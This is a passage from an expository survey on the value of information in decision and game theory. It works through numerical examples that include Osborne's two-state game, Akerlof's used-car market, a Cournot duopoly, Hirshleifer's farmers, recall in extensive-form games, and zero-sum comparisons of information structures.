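Her prior determines whether she learns and how likely each result is, but not how sure she is when she stops. She stops at 0.75 because becoming surer would cost more than it would add to her payoff. This is one answer to Keynes's worry that an inquirer who follows Locke's advice could never stop.

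An agent who designs her own experiment can also make good use of a small amount of information. If her prior is 0.7, an experiment that moves her belief to 0.65 or 0.75 with equal probability costs 0.005 and gains nothing, because she makes the same guess in both cases. She does better with a test that has a 1% chance of lowering her belief to 0.3 and otherwise raises it to about 0.704. If her belief falls to 0.3, she changes her guess, which raises her chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.7. The average gain is 0.004 and the cost is about 0.0032.

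Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves this generally. He measures the amount of information by the average of a convex function of this kind and assumes that the agent gets the most useful experiment of each size. The first small amount then has positive marginal value, and returns never increase after that. In the example above, where the amount is twice the variance, the first small amount is worth about 1.25 per unit at a prior of 0.7 and exactly 1 at 0.75. At higher priors it is worth less than it costs, so she buys nothing.

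If the agent has finitely many acts and an adversary instead picks the least useful experiment of each size, small amounts of information are worthless at almost every prior. Radner and Stiglitz's result is therefore as much about the kinds of information people can get as about information itself. For example, a traveller who can find only mediocre guides cannot choose one who is nearly always silent but very reliable when he speaks.

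### What makes information more valuable

Blackwell compared experiments by asking which is worth more in every decision problem. Whitmeyer instead compares decision problems, asking when every experiment is worth more in one than in another, whatever the prior. This holds exactly when the first problem's value function minus the second's is convex.

To see why, let D be the first value function minus the second. An experiment's value in the first problem minus its value in the second equals the average of D over the posteriors minus D at the prior. If D is convex, this difference is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. If D is not convex, its graph rises above the straight line between some two of its points. An experiment with those two posteriors is then worth less in the first problem than in the second for some prior between them.

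Whitmeyer's main example involves a doctor whose patient has an injured hand, and an insurer that decides which treatments to cover. His version has three possible conditions, but two are enough to show the idea. The payoffs here are invented.

| Treatment | Sprain | Displaced fracture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Cast | 0 | 1 |
| Rehabilitation exercises | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Surgery | −1.6 | 1.4 |

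If an insurer that covers only a cast adds exercises, some information becomes more valuable to the doctor and some less. When only the cast is covered, she uses it if she thinks a fracture more likely than not. At a prior of 0.5, a scan that would move her to 0.45 or 0.55 is then worth 0.05. When exercises are covered too, she prescribes them at every belief between 0.4 and 0.6, so that scan is worth nothing. But at a prior of 0.4, a scan that would move her to 0.35 or 0.45 is worth nothing without the exercises and 0.025 with them.

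Adding surgery instead never makes a scan less valuable. Surgery is best only when the probability of a fracture is above 0.8, where the cast used to be best, so the choice between a cast and no treatment doesn't change. D is zero up to 0.8 and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex. At a prior of 0.5, the value of a perfect scan rises from 0.5 to 0.7. For any finite list of acts, Whitmeyer shows that adding one useful act makes all information more valuable exactly when a single old act used to be best at all the beliefs where the new act is now best.

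He also asks whether the doctor would choose to learn more if she could design her own scan. If D is convex, she never chooses a strictly less informative scan than before. With two possible conditions, she can always do best by choosing a scan at least as informative as before. With three or more, she may choose to learn about something different. For example, if surgery is an option, she might check whether a fracture is displaced rather than whether there is one at all.

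Taking away options can increase the value of some experiments, as withdrawing exercises does for the first scan at a prior of 0.5. But it cannot increase the value of every experiment at every prior if the removal matters and at least one of the remaining acts was uniquely best at some belief. An insurer that wants doctors to order more scans therefore needs to know what they already believe and what the scans are like before it can safely withdraw a treatment.

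Making the agent more risk averse has no general effect either, except in rare cases that a tiny change in her payoffs would eliminate. In the investment with a possible loss of $10, the investor who cares only about expected money invests if the probability of a gain is above 1/3, while the cautious investor invests only if it is above 4/7. A report that moves their belief from 0.35 to either 0.2 or 0.5 could therefore change only the first investor's decision, while one that moves it from 0.65 to either 0.5 or 0.8 could change only the cautious investor's.

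Wealth has a clearer effect on someone with the cautious investor's kind of utility. If she becomes $10 poorer, every difference in utility doubles, so information is worth twice as much to her in utility. But her buying price in dollars stays the same, because each dollar she pays also reduces her utility by twice as much.

Whitmeyer's condition has a simple interpretation. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, considers someone choosing a starter in an unfamiliar restaurant. If she may choose a dessert as well, and her enjoyment of the two courses adds up, information about the restaurant is worth at least as much to her as when she could choose only a starter. If she may have a starter or a dessert but not both, the information may be worth more or less than before, depending on what it is. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information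 More Valuable*, proves that every experiment is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added together.

The proof uses the fact that the convex difference D is itself the value function of some decision. In the surgery example, this decision is whether to accept a bet that wins 0.4 if there is a fracture and loses 1.6 if there is only a sprain. Surgery has the same payoffs as a cast together with that bet.

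### When the state keeps changing

Good's theorem compares acting on a given question with and without an observation. If the state changes while the agent observes, waiting for another observation also changes the question. In *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, Shaiderman and Solan (2026) consider a navy searching for a submarine that moves every day. Each day the navy checks one place and learns only whether the submarine is there. It aims to name the right place on the last day.

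Suppose there are two bays, and the submarine stays where it is with probability 0.7 each day. If the navy considers both bays equally likely, a guess today is right with probability 0.5. If it searches today and guesses tomorrow, it is right with probability 0.7. But if it already knows where the submarine is today, a guess today is certain to be right, and waiting reduces its chance to 0.7. A navy that has to guess tomorrow is never worse off for having searched today. The loss comes from waiting, because the submarine may move, which makes its location tomorrow harder to guess than its location today.

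Shaiderman and Solan prove that a longer search never lowers the best attainable payoff if the navy's initial probabilities are stationary, meaning that the submarine's movements alone would leave them unchanged from day to day. The benefit of searching longer also shrinks quickly, since with k places and payoffs between 0 and 1, the payoff on day n is at most (1 − 1/k)^(n−1) below its eventual limit. In some cases the payoff reaches that limit within a few days, but in others every extra day can help. For example, if the submarine moves each day to one of the two neighbouring places on a circle of four, the navy's chance of naming the right place approaches one half as the search gets longer but never reaches it.

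### The value of information without known payoffs

All these prices depend on the agent's payoffs, but someone who designs a filing system or a privacy rule may not know what people will use the information to decide. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the best expected payoff with the information by the best expected payoff without it, and measures the information's value as the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce.

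Their example is a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer gets 1 for buying a good car or turning down a bad one, and 0 otherwise. Without an inspection she expects 0.5, and with a perfect one she is sure of 1, so the ratio is 2. No other payoffs could make the ratio larger. Her expected payoff with an inspection is the sum of two contributions, one from the case where the car is good and one from the case where it is bad. Without an inspection she can still choose the act that secures the larger contribution, which is at least half the sum.

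The same reasoning gives 2 as the largest ratio for any choice between two acts in two states, including the walker's. With her actual payoffs, a perfect forecast raises her expectation from 5 to 7, a ratio of only 1.4. A ratio for particular payoffs also depends on where one puts zero. Adding 5 to every entry in her table would leave her choices and her buying price unchanged but lower the ratio to 1.2. The maximum over all payoffs avoids this problem, though it can greatly overstate what the information is worth to a particular person.

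In longer problems, the agent acts several times, with chance events between her choices. Berker and colleagues look for groups of outcomes in which a fully informed agent could reach every outcome with a single plan, but no uninformed plan could reach more than one. If the agent never forgets what she has seen or done, the value of perfect information equals the size of the largest such group, so it is always a whole number.

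Finding that number is hard. If the payoffs are known, one can calculate the value of perfect information by working backwards through the decision tree, but without them one has to search through the plans an informed agent might follow, and there may be a huge number of these. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given plan reaches the threshold, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a plan in every case. A method that did so would also give fast methods for a great many other problems that have no known fast method.

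Their proof starts from the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many different items as possible, which is known to be hard. They turn any such problem into a decision tree whose value of perfect information equals the largest number of items the sets can cover. Unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee an approximation better than about 63% of the true value.

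Berker and colleagues also measure the value of restoring an agent's memory when she forgets things she once knew. This value need not be a whole number, and in one of their examples it is 5/2. It is even harder to compute, because checking that the informed agent's plan reaches the threshold can be difficult even when the plan is given. The value of perfect information becomes manageable to compute if no more than a few situations ever look alike to the agent when she has to choose, as with the used-car buyer, who faces only two.

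## Why information can hurt when others respond to it

In the previous section, nobody reacted to what the agents learned. In a game, free information can leave a player worse off, even if it is true and she uses it as well as possible, because the other players may act differently once they know she has it.

### A game with two states

Osborne's *An Introduction to Game Theory* (2000) illustrates this with a small game. Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L, M or R without seeing his choice. There are two equally likely states. T gives player 1 a payoff of 1 whatever player 2 does, while B gives him 2 if she chooses L and 0 otherwise.

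Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell. Player 2 gets 2 from L in either state. R gives her 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and M gives her 0 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. If player 1 chooses T, player 2 gets only a tenth of these payoffs. (Osborne's version allows any fraction below one half.)

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 chooses T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, player 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
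| State 2, player 1 chooses T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, player 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows the state. M and R each fit the state half the time, so player 2 expects 1.5 from either if player 1 chooses B, and 0.15 if he chooses T. L gives her 2 if he chooses B and 0.2 if he chooses T, so she chooses L whatever she expects him to do. Player 1 can work this out, so he chooses B, which gives him 2 instead of 1. This is the only equilibrium, and both players get 2.

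Now suppose player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows that she has learned it but not which state it is. The action that fits the state gives her 3 if he chooses B and 0.3 if he chooses T, while L would give her 2 and 0.2. She therefore takes that action whatever he does and never chooses L. B would then give him nothing, so he switches to T. This is again the only equilibrium. Player 2 now gets 0.3 instead of 2, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

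Savage argued that a person can always ignore an observation. Player 2 would like to ignore hers and go back to L, but player 1 has no reason to believe that she will. If he expected L, he would choose B, and she could then use what she knows to get 3 instead of 2.

### What player 1 believes

If player 2 learns the state in secret, player 1 still expects L and chooses B. She takes the action that fits the state and gets 3, while he gets 0. He might also believe wrongly that she knows the state. He would then choose T, and the best she could do is 0.2 from L. Her payoffs in all four cases are:

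| | Player 1 thinks she does not know the state | Player 1 thinks she knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know the state | 2 | 0.2 |
| She knows the state | 3 | 0.3 |

Good's theorem applies within each column, where player 1's choice stays the same and she does better if she knows the state. But learning the state openly moves her from the top left of the table to the bottom right. She would gain 1 if player 1 stayed with B, but she loses 2.7 because he switches to T.

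Wheeler attributes the loss to a dependence between acts and states. For player 2, player 1's choice is part of the state that determines her payoff, and by accepting the information openly she changes how likely player 1 is to make each choice. The nervous speaker had a similar problem, except that knowing the size of her audience made her own performance worse on average.

In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) proves that if only one player becomes better informed and the others are unaware of it, she cannot be worse off in equilibrium. Many people say that more information can hurt a player even if everyone else's information stays the same, but Neyman objects that they are comparing the equilibria of two different games. When player 2 openly learns the state, player 1 learns that player 2 is informed, so player 1's information changes too. Neyman argues that the two situations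 should be treated as parts of one larger game, and his result applies to the equilibria of that game.

Suppose that in the two-state game player 2 learns the state with probability q, and that player 1 knows q but not whether she has learned the state. B gives him 2(1 − q) on average, so he chooses B if q is below one half and T if it is above. If q is 0.4, player 2 gets 3 when she is informed and 2 when she is not. If q is 0.6, she gets 0.3 and 0.2. In both cases she does better when she is informed, but she is much worse off when q is 0.6, because player 1 then thinks she is more likely to be informed and chooses T.

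### The dealer who knows his cars

Wheeler compares Osborne's game with the market for used cars that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 8 to the dealer and 10 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 2 to the dealer and 4 to a buyer. The dealer and the buyer always agree on a price halfway between what the car is worth to each of them.

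If neither the dealer nor the buyer can tell good cars from bad, a car is worth 5 on average to the dealer and 7 to the buyer. They trade at 6, and each gains 1. If the dealer can tell and the buyer knows it, only bad cars are sold, at a price of 3, because the buyer would pay at most 7 for a car of average quality and the dealer will not sell a good one for less than 8. Each side then gains 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. A dealer who had secretly learned to tell the difference could keep the good cars and sell the bad ones at 6, for an average gain of 2.

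Dealers usually address this problem by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which bring buyers' information closer to their own. Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if dealers knew as little as buyers.

### Seeing a rival's output

A player can also lose by learning what someone else has done. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce. Let the outputs be q₁ and q₂, let the price be 1 − q₁ − q₂, and suppose production costs nothing. Firm 2's profit is

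q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂),

which is largest when q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. If the firms choose at the same time, firm 1's best output is likewise (1 − q₂)/2. Both conditions hold only if each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

Now suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's output before choosing its own. Firm 1 can count on firm 2 to produce (1 − q₁)/2, which leaves a price of (1 − q₁)/2 and gives firm 1 a profit of

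q₁(1 − q₁)/2.

Firm 1's profit is largest at q₁ = 1/2. Firm 2 then produces 1/4 and the price falls to 1/4. Firm 1 earns 1/8, more than before, but firm 2 earns only 1/16.

In this example the information has no direct use. When the firms choose at the same time, firm 2 already correctly predicts that firm 1 will produce 1/3. If it could see firm 1's output in secret, it would see 1/3 and earn 1/9 as before.

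Firm 2 could announce that it will produce 1/3 however much it sees firm 1 produce. If firm 1 believed this, its own best output would be 1/3 and both would earn 1/9. But the threat is not credible, because if firm 1 produced 1/2 anyway, carrying out the threat would push the price down to 1/6 and earn firm 2 1/18, less than the 1/16 it could earn by producing 1/4.

### News that destroys insurance

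In the cases so far, only one player has learned something new. News that reaches everyone at once can also do harm. In *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) credit this observation to the American economist Jack Hirshleifer.

Suppose two farmers face a summer that is equally likely to be wet or dry. One will harvest 100 sacks of corn if it is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the other will harvest 100 if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with. Before they know the weather, they can agree that whoever has a harvest will give half of it to the other. Each is then sure of 50 sacks, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

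If a perfect public forecast arrives before the farmers sign the agreement, the one who will have a harvest no longer has a reason to share his harvest. Each farmer therefore has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. He would get the same utility from 25 sacks for certain, so the forecast harms him as much as losing half of his 50 sacks would. A forecast that arrived after they signed would do no harm.

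If only one farmer sees the forecast and the other still offers the agreement, the informed farmer can turn it down when his own harvest is coming and accept it when it is not. He then expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 8.54, while the other farmer's expectation falls to about 3.54.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, describes a market in which private knowledge is profitable but public knowledge is worthless. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year with probability 0.6 or 80 with probability 0.4. People can trade claims to next year's corn that are valid in only one of these two states. Since they all have the same endowments, beliefs and preferences, prices settle where nobody wants to trade. A claim to one unit in the good state costs 0.3 units of present corn, and one in the bad state costs 0.5.

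If one person learns privately that the good state is coming, he can sell his 80 bad-state claims for 40 units and buy 133 more good-state claims. Hirshleifer calculates that knowing the state privately and with certainty raises a person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. It rises to 10.88 if he can speculate with everything he owns and then announce what he knows, so that prices move in his favour. If everyone learns the state at the same time, prices adjust immediately, everyone keeps the corn they started with, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The forecast adds no corn, so the community should pay nothing for it, although each member would pay a good deal to be the only one with it.

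Public knowledge becomes useful once people can change what they produce. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow either 25 units in the good state or 24 in the bad one. At the original prices, the first crop is worth 7.5 and the second 12, so everyone plants for the bad state. If they all learn that the good state is coming, they plant for that instead and have more to eat. But someone who learns it privately still plants for the bad state, because he can sell the claims to that crop for 12 and buy 40 units in the good state instead of growing 25.

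### Which equilibria to compare

Many games have several equilibria, and Bertschinger and colleagues point out that the value of information then depends on which equilibria one picks before and after the information changes. A lone decision maker may have several best acts, but they all give her the same expected payoff.

Awaya and Krishna use an investment game in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other does not. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or −0.3, and neither player knows which. The average of θ is 0.3, so in one equilibrium both players invest and each expects 0.3. In another, neither invests, because a player who invested alone would expect −0.7.

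If a public announcement reveals θ, nobody invests when θ is −0.3. When θ is 0.9, both investing is again an equilibrium, and so is neither investing, because investing alone would give −0.1. Before they hear the announcement, the players therefore expect a payoff of either 0.45 or 0. The table gives the announcement's value for each possible comparison.

| | Both invest after good news | Neither invests after good news |
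|---|---|---|
| Both invest without the announcement | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| Neither invests without the announcement | 0.45 | 0 |

The Cournot example has the same ambiguity. Suppose firm 2 plans to produce 1/3 whatever it sees, and firm 1 produces 1/3. Neither can gain by changing its plan, so this is an equilibrium even though firm 2's threat is not credible. Firm 2 would then lose nothing by seeing firm 1's output. Economists usually rule out such equilibria by requiring each player's plan to be the best one after every possible move, a condition called subgame perfection. Only the equilibrium in which firm 2 earns 1/16 meets this condition.

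Subgame perfection does not help with the investment game because the players move at the same time. One can instead compare the equilibria that are best for a particular player, as Whitmeyer does for his receiver. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) sets a stricter test, in which some equilibrium with better information must be at least as good for the players as every equilibrium with worse information.

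Information can also change the number of equilibria. In another of Osborne's examples, two players each choose L or R. They get 2 each if both choose L, 1 each if both choose R, and 0 if their choices differ. These payoffs are the same in all three states, X, Y and Z, except that in state X player 1 gets 3 by choosing R when player 2 chooses L. Player 2 cannot tell X from Y and gives X a probability of 3/4. Player 1 cannot tell Y from Z and gives Y a probability of 3/4.

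In state X, player 1 does better with R whatever player 2 does. When player 2 cannot tell X from Y, she therefore expects him to choose R with probability at least 3/4. R gives her at least 0.75 and L at most 0.5, so she chooses R. By the same calculation, player 1 chooses R when he cannot tell Y from Z, and player 2 then chooses R in Z as well.

In state Z, each player knows the other's payoffs, and player 1 is unsure only whether player 2 knows player 1's payoffs. That doubt alone leaves a single equilibrium, in which they get 1 each. Without it, both choosing L would be an equilibrium, but so would both choosing R, so the extra information might or might not help them.

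Awaya and Krishna apply this kind of reasoning to the investment game and find that a player who knows more than her rival can earn less. Suppose θ is equally likely to be −1, 0.8 or 2. Player 1 knows θ, while player 2 sees only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when θ is 0.8. In the only equilibrium, player 2 invests after a good signal, and player 1 invests unless θ is −1.

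When θ is −1 or 2, the two players earn the same as each other. When θ is 0.8, player 1 knows everything about the investment but not whether player 2 will join him. He invests and expects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3. Player 2 invests only after a good signal, which rules out −1, the only value at which player 1 does not invest. She can therefore be sure that he is investing, and she expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Awaya and Krishna stress that this compares the two players and does not show that player 1 would gain by knowing less.

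### How often a little more information hurts

The examples mostly compare knowing nothing with knowing everything. Bertschinger and colleagues instead ask what happens if a player's source of information changes very slightly. Their marginal value of information is the change in her expected payoff divided by the change in the amount of information. To avoid jumping between equilibria, they follow a single one as the source changes. They measure the amount of information by

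Σ_s P(s) Σ_θ μ(θ|s) ln[μ(θ|s)/μ(θ)],

which is zero if the signal never changes her beliefs and grows as it tells her more about the state.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game some small change makes this ratio negative, unless the allowed changes are restricted. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a source has two adjustable features. Raising either by one unit adds one unit of information, but raising the first adds 2 to the player's payoff and raising the second adds only 1. If the first goes up by 0.01 and the second goes down by 0.015, she has 0.005 less information and her payoff is 0.005 higher. Such a change exists whenever payoff and information do not respond to the two features in the same proportion. They also give conditions under which a change can reduce every player's information and make every player better off.

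The same thing can happen to someone who is not playing a game, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The cautious forecaster who always predicted rain on rainy days provides slightly more information by this measure than the original forecaster, 0.32 bits against 0.30. But the walker with a heavy umbrella does better with the original forecaster, who tells her more of what she needs to know.

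Blackwell's theorem guarantees that a lone decision maker never gains from adding noise to a signal, but a player in a game can. Suppose that in the two-state game player 2 sees a signal that is right with probability a in either state, and player 1 knows this. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 gets 3a from following the signal and 2 from choosing L. If a is below 2/3, she ignores the signal and chooses L, and both players get 2. If a is above 2/3, she follows the signal, player 1 switches to T, and she gets 0.3a.

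Her payoff therefore drops from 2 to about 0.2 once the signal's accuracy passes 2/3, and rises only to 0.3 when the signal is perfect. Making a perfect signal noisy enough to be right 60% of the time would raise her payoff from 0.3 to 2. The marginal value of accuracy is zero below the threshold and positive above it, so all the harm comes from the small improvement that makes the signal worth following.

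### Remembering what one has done

A player can also gain information by remembering her own past moves. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving one player a perfect memory can hurt everyone, including that player. In the paper's example, Alice can walk away with her small savings or entrust them to an investment program called Bobble, starting with a free trial. If Bobble defects during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a little compensation. If it cooperates, it gets access to her money and can invest it for her or run off with it.

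The following payoffs are invented. If Alice walks away, she gets 1 and Bobble gets 0. If Bobble cooperates both times, they each get 5. If it cooperates in the trial and then takes the money, it gets 8 and Alice gets 0. If it defects in the trial, it gets 0.

Suppose Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over. It then has to cooperate with the same probability, c, in both situations, and its expected payoff is

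5c² + 8c(1 − c) = 8c − 3c².

This keeps rising until c reaches 1, because a program that sometimes defects risks doing so during the trial. Bobble therefore always cooperates, Alice trusts it, and both get 5. If Bobble can remember, it will cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and walks away, so her payoff falls from 5 to 1 and Bobble's from 5 to 0. If she didn't know Bobble could remember, she would still trust it and Bobble would get 8.

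Berker and colleagues prove that the loss from better recall can be arbitrarily large for every player. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer. Under some weaker definitions of equilibrium, better recall can hurt even a player who is playing alone. They regard this as a fault in those definitions, since a lone player can always ignore what she remembers, and they propose stricter definitions that avoid it.

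## Games in which being better informed cannot hurt

In Osborne's game, player 2 lost by openly learning the state because player 1 responded by switching to T. In some kinds of game, being better informed cannot leave a player worse off, however the others respond. This is true if the players' interests are completely opposed, and in a weaker sense if they coincide.

### Zero-sum games

A game is *zero-sum* if each player loses whatever the other gains. Suppose two states are equally likely. Player 1 chooses T or B and, at the same time, player 2 chooses L or R. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount in the table.

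| | State 1, L | State 1, R | State 2, L | State 2, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If neither player knows the state, player 1 gets 1/2 on average from T against L or B against R, and nothing from the other combinations. If she tosses a coin to choose between T and B, she expects 1/4 whether player 2 chooses L or R. If he tosses a coin to choose between L and R, she can't expect more than 1/4 from either T or B. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee herself whatever player 2 does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that player 2 can always hold her to this amount. Every equilibrium therefore gives her the same payoff, so we don't have to decide which equilibria to compare.

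Now suppose she learns the state, and he knows that she has. She chooses T in state 1 and B in state 2. He pays in state 1 if he chooses L and in state 2 if he chooses R, so she expects 1/2 either way. He can prevent her from expecting more than 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose between L and R. The value of the game has risen from 1/4 to 1/2, so learning the state is worth 1/4 to her.

More information can never lower the value for the player who gets it, because she can ignore it and use her old strategy. That strategy guarantees her as much as before, since a guarantee covers everything her opponent might do, including anything he does because he knows she is informed. In Osborne's game, learning the state raised the payoff that player 2 could guarantee herself from 0.2 to 0.3. But she had been getting 2 without the information, far more than she could guarantee.

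She may gain less if her opponent knows that she is informed. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.6 in the payment game. If neither player knows the state, she chooses T with probability 0.4, he chooses L with probability 0.4, and the value is 0.24. If she learns the state in secret, she expects 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If he knows that she has learned the state but doesn't know it himself, he always chooses R, so he pays only in state 2 and she expects 0.4. She therefore gains 0.16 from learning the state openly and a further 0.08 if she learns it in secret.

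Repeated play can reduce her gain almost to zero. Suppose the two states are again equally likely, the state stays the same for many rounds, and player 2 sees her choices but neither player sees the payments until the end. If she chooses T because she knows it is state 1, he can work out the state and choose R from then on. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who studied such games in the 1960s, showed that in a very long game she can average hardly more than 1/4 per round. She can get 1/4 without using her information, by tossing a coin in every round. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, consider a player who learns which group of states contains the true one. They find that her payoffs never fall when the groups are split into smaller ones, and that this is the only general restriction on her payoffs.

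The value also depends on what player 2 knows. In the original payment game, if he knows the state, he chooses R in state 1 and L in state 2, and never pays.

| | Player 2 does not know the state | Player 2 knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not know the state | 1/4 | 0 |
| Player 1 knows the state | 1/2 | 0 |

A public announcement of the state would therefore lower her payoff from 1/4 to 0. Her own information does not hurt her here, but he gains more from his information than she does from hers.

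### Comparing what both players know

An *information structure* gives the probability of every combination of a state, a signal for player 1 and a signal for player 2. It describes both players' experiments and any connection between their signals.

In a zero-sum game, player 1 is never worse off if her own signals improve or player 2's get noisier. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, proved that these two changes account for every case in which one information structure is at least as good for her as another in all such games. A structure u is at least as good for her as v exactly when adding noise to her signals in u can give the same structure as adding noise to player 2's signals in v. This condition is sufficient because noise in her signals cannot make u better for her, and noise in his cannot make v worse, so if the two resulting structures are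 the same, u must be at least as good as v. The harder part of the proof is showing that no other comparisons hold in every game. If player 2 has no choice to make, the criterion reduces to Blackwell's.

Pęski's proof covered finitely many states and signals. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, extended the comparison to signals that can take any value in a continuous range, such as a temperature reading.

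### The largest possible gain

Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022), in *Value-based distance between information structures*, ask how much player 1 could gain if the information structure changed from u to v and she faced whichever zero-sum game made the change most valuable. They limit payoffs to the range from −1 to 1, since otherwise one could make the gain as large as one liked by raising the stakes. Write val(u, g) for the value of game g under structure u. Their formula is

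max over g of [val(v, g) − val(u, g)] = min over q₁ and q₂ of ‖q₁.u − v.q₂‖.

Here q₁.u is the structure u after adding noise q₁ to player 1's signals, and v.q₂ is v after adding noise q₂ to player 2's. The double bars denote the distance between two structures, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each combination of state and signals. The right-hand side is therefore the smallest distance that can be reached by making player 1 worse informed in u and player 2 worse informed in v. If that distance is zero, no game makes v better than u for player 1, which is Pęski's result again.

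The gain cannot exceed this distance. Adding the noise can only lower the value under u and raise it under v, so the gap between the values of q₁.u and v.q₂ is at least as large as the original gap. No payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value, so if the players behave the same way under two structures, their expected payoffs differ by at most the distance between the structures. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that some game makes the gain this large, using the fact that a strategy turns signals into acts just as noise turns signals into other signals.

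Suppose that nobody knows the state in u, only player 1 knows it in v, and the two states are equally likely. In v, the combinations "state 1, signal 1" and "state 2, signal 2" each have probability 1/2. In u, noise can only give her a signal unrelated to the state. If signals 1 and 2 are equally likely, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The probability of each combination then differs by 1/4 between the two structures, so the differences sum to a distance of 1, and no other noise makes it smaller. Knowing the state could gain her this much in a game where she guesses it and gets 1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong. Rescaling the payoffs of the payment game to range from −1 to 1 would double her gain there to 1/2, half the maximum.

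The guessing game needs no opponent. Gensbittel and colleagues show more generally that if the players' signals are independent given the state, the most an extra signal could be worth to a player in any zero-sum game equals the most it could be worth to a lone decision maker.

They also ask how one piece of information affects the maximum value of another. If the traveller at the crossroads has already asked one guide, and the guides' errors are independent, the most that a second guide could be worth in any game is no higher than before. A second guide was worth more to her than the first in the earlier example, but that was one decision, and this result is about the maximum over all games. Information for the opponent can raise the maximum value of a player's own information. Suppose player 2 has to guess the state, and player 1 can find out whether his source is misleading him that day.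 This is useless to her if he has no source, but if he has one and relies on it, she can raise the stakes on the days when it is wrong.

### Knowing that the other player knows

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which two players need to coordinate, but only one of them knows the state at first. If the state calls for a change of plan, her computer e-mails the other player's computer, which sends a confirmation, and the confirmations go back and forth until one gets lost. Both players will probably know the state, but it never becomes common knowledge. In this game, the lack of common knowledge makes a large difference to what the players can achieve in equilibrium, however rarely messages get lost.

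In zero-sum games, it makes hardly any difference whether the state is common knowledge or each player is just very likely to be nearly sure of it. Suppose each player has a probability of at least 1 − ε of receiving a signal that makes her at least that confident of one particular state. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that the value of any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1 is then within 20ε of what it would be if the state were common knowledge. If ε is 0.001, the difference is at most 0.02. In an earlier draft, they explain that common knowledge helps people who want to coordinate, and players with opposed interests have nothing to coordinate on.

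Players' beliefs about each other's beliefs can still matter in zero-sum games. A lone decision maker who keeps getting more signals eventually has little to gain from any further ones, whatever decision she faces. Gensbittel and colleagues show that the same need not hold for two players, by constructing an endless chain of signals given to them in turn. However many of these signals the players already have, there is a zero-sum game whose value changes by at least a fixed amount if they get more. Gensbittel and colleagues prove only that this amount is at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but they suspect it is much larger.

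Their measure is of little use outside zero-sum games. Suppose two finite information structures lead to different beliefs about the state or about the other player's beliefs, and neither can be split into cases that both players can always tell apart. Then in some game, changing from one structure to the other changes a player's equilibrium payoff by almost the whole range from −1 to 1. In that game, player 1's payoff depends on a choice by player 2 that reveals which structure they are in. In a zero-sum game, player 2 would lose whatever player 1 gained this way, which would change his choice. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) therefore compares sources of public information by whether one can match the equilibrium outcomes of another in every game.

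### Games with a common interest

If all players receive the same payoff, the plan that maximizes it is an equilibrium, because anyone who could gain by departing from the plan would also raise the common payoff. Better-informed players can still follow their old plan, so the payoff in the best equilibrium cannot fall. But they may not reach that equilibrium. In the investment game, for example, both players might decline to invest after good news.

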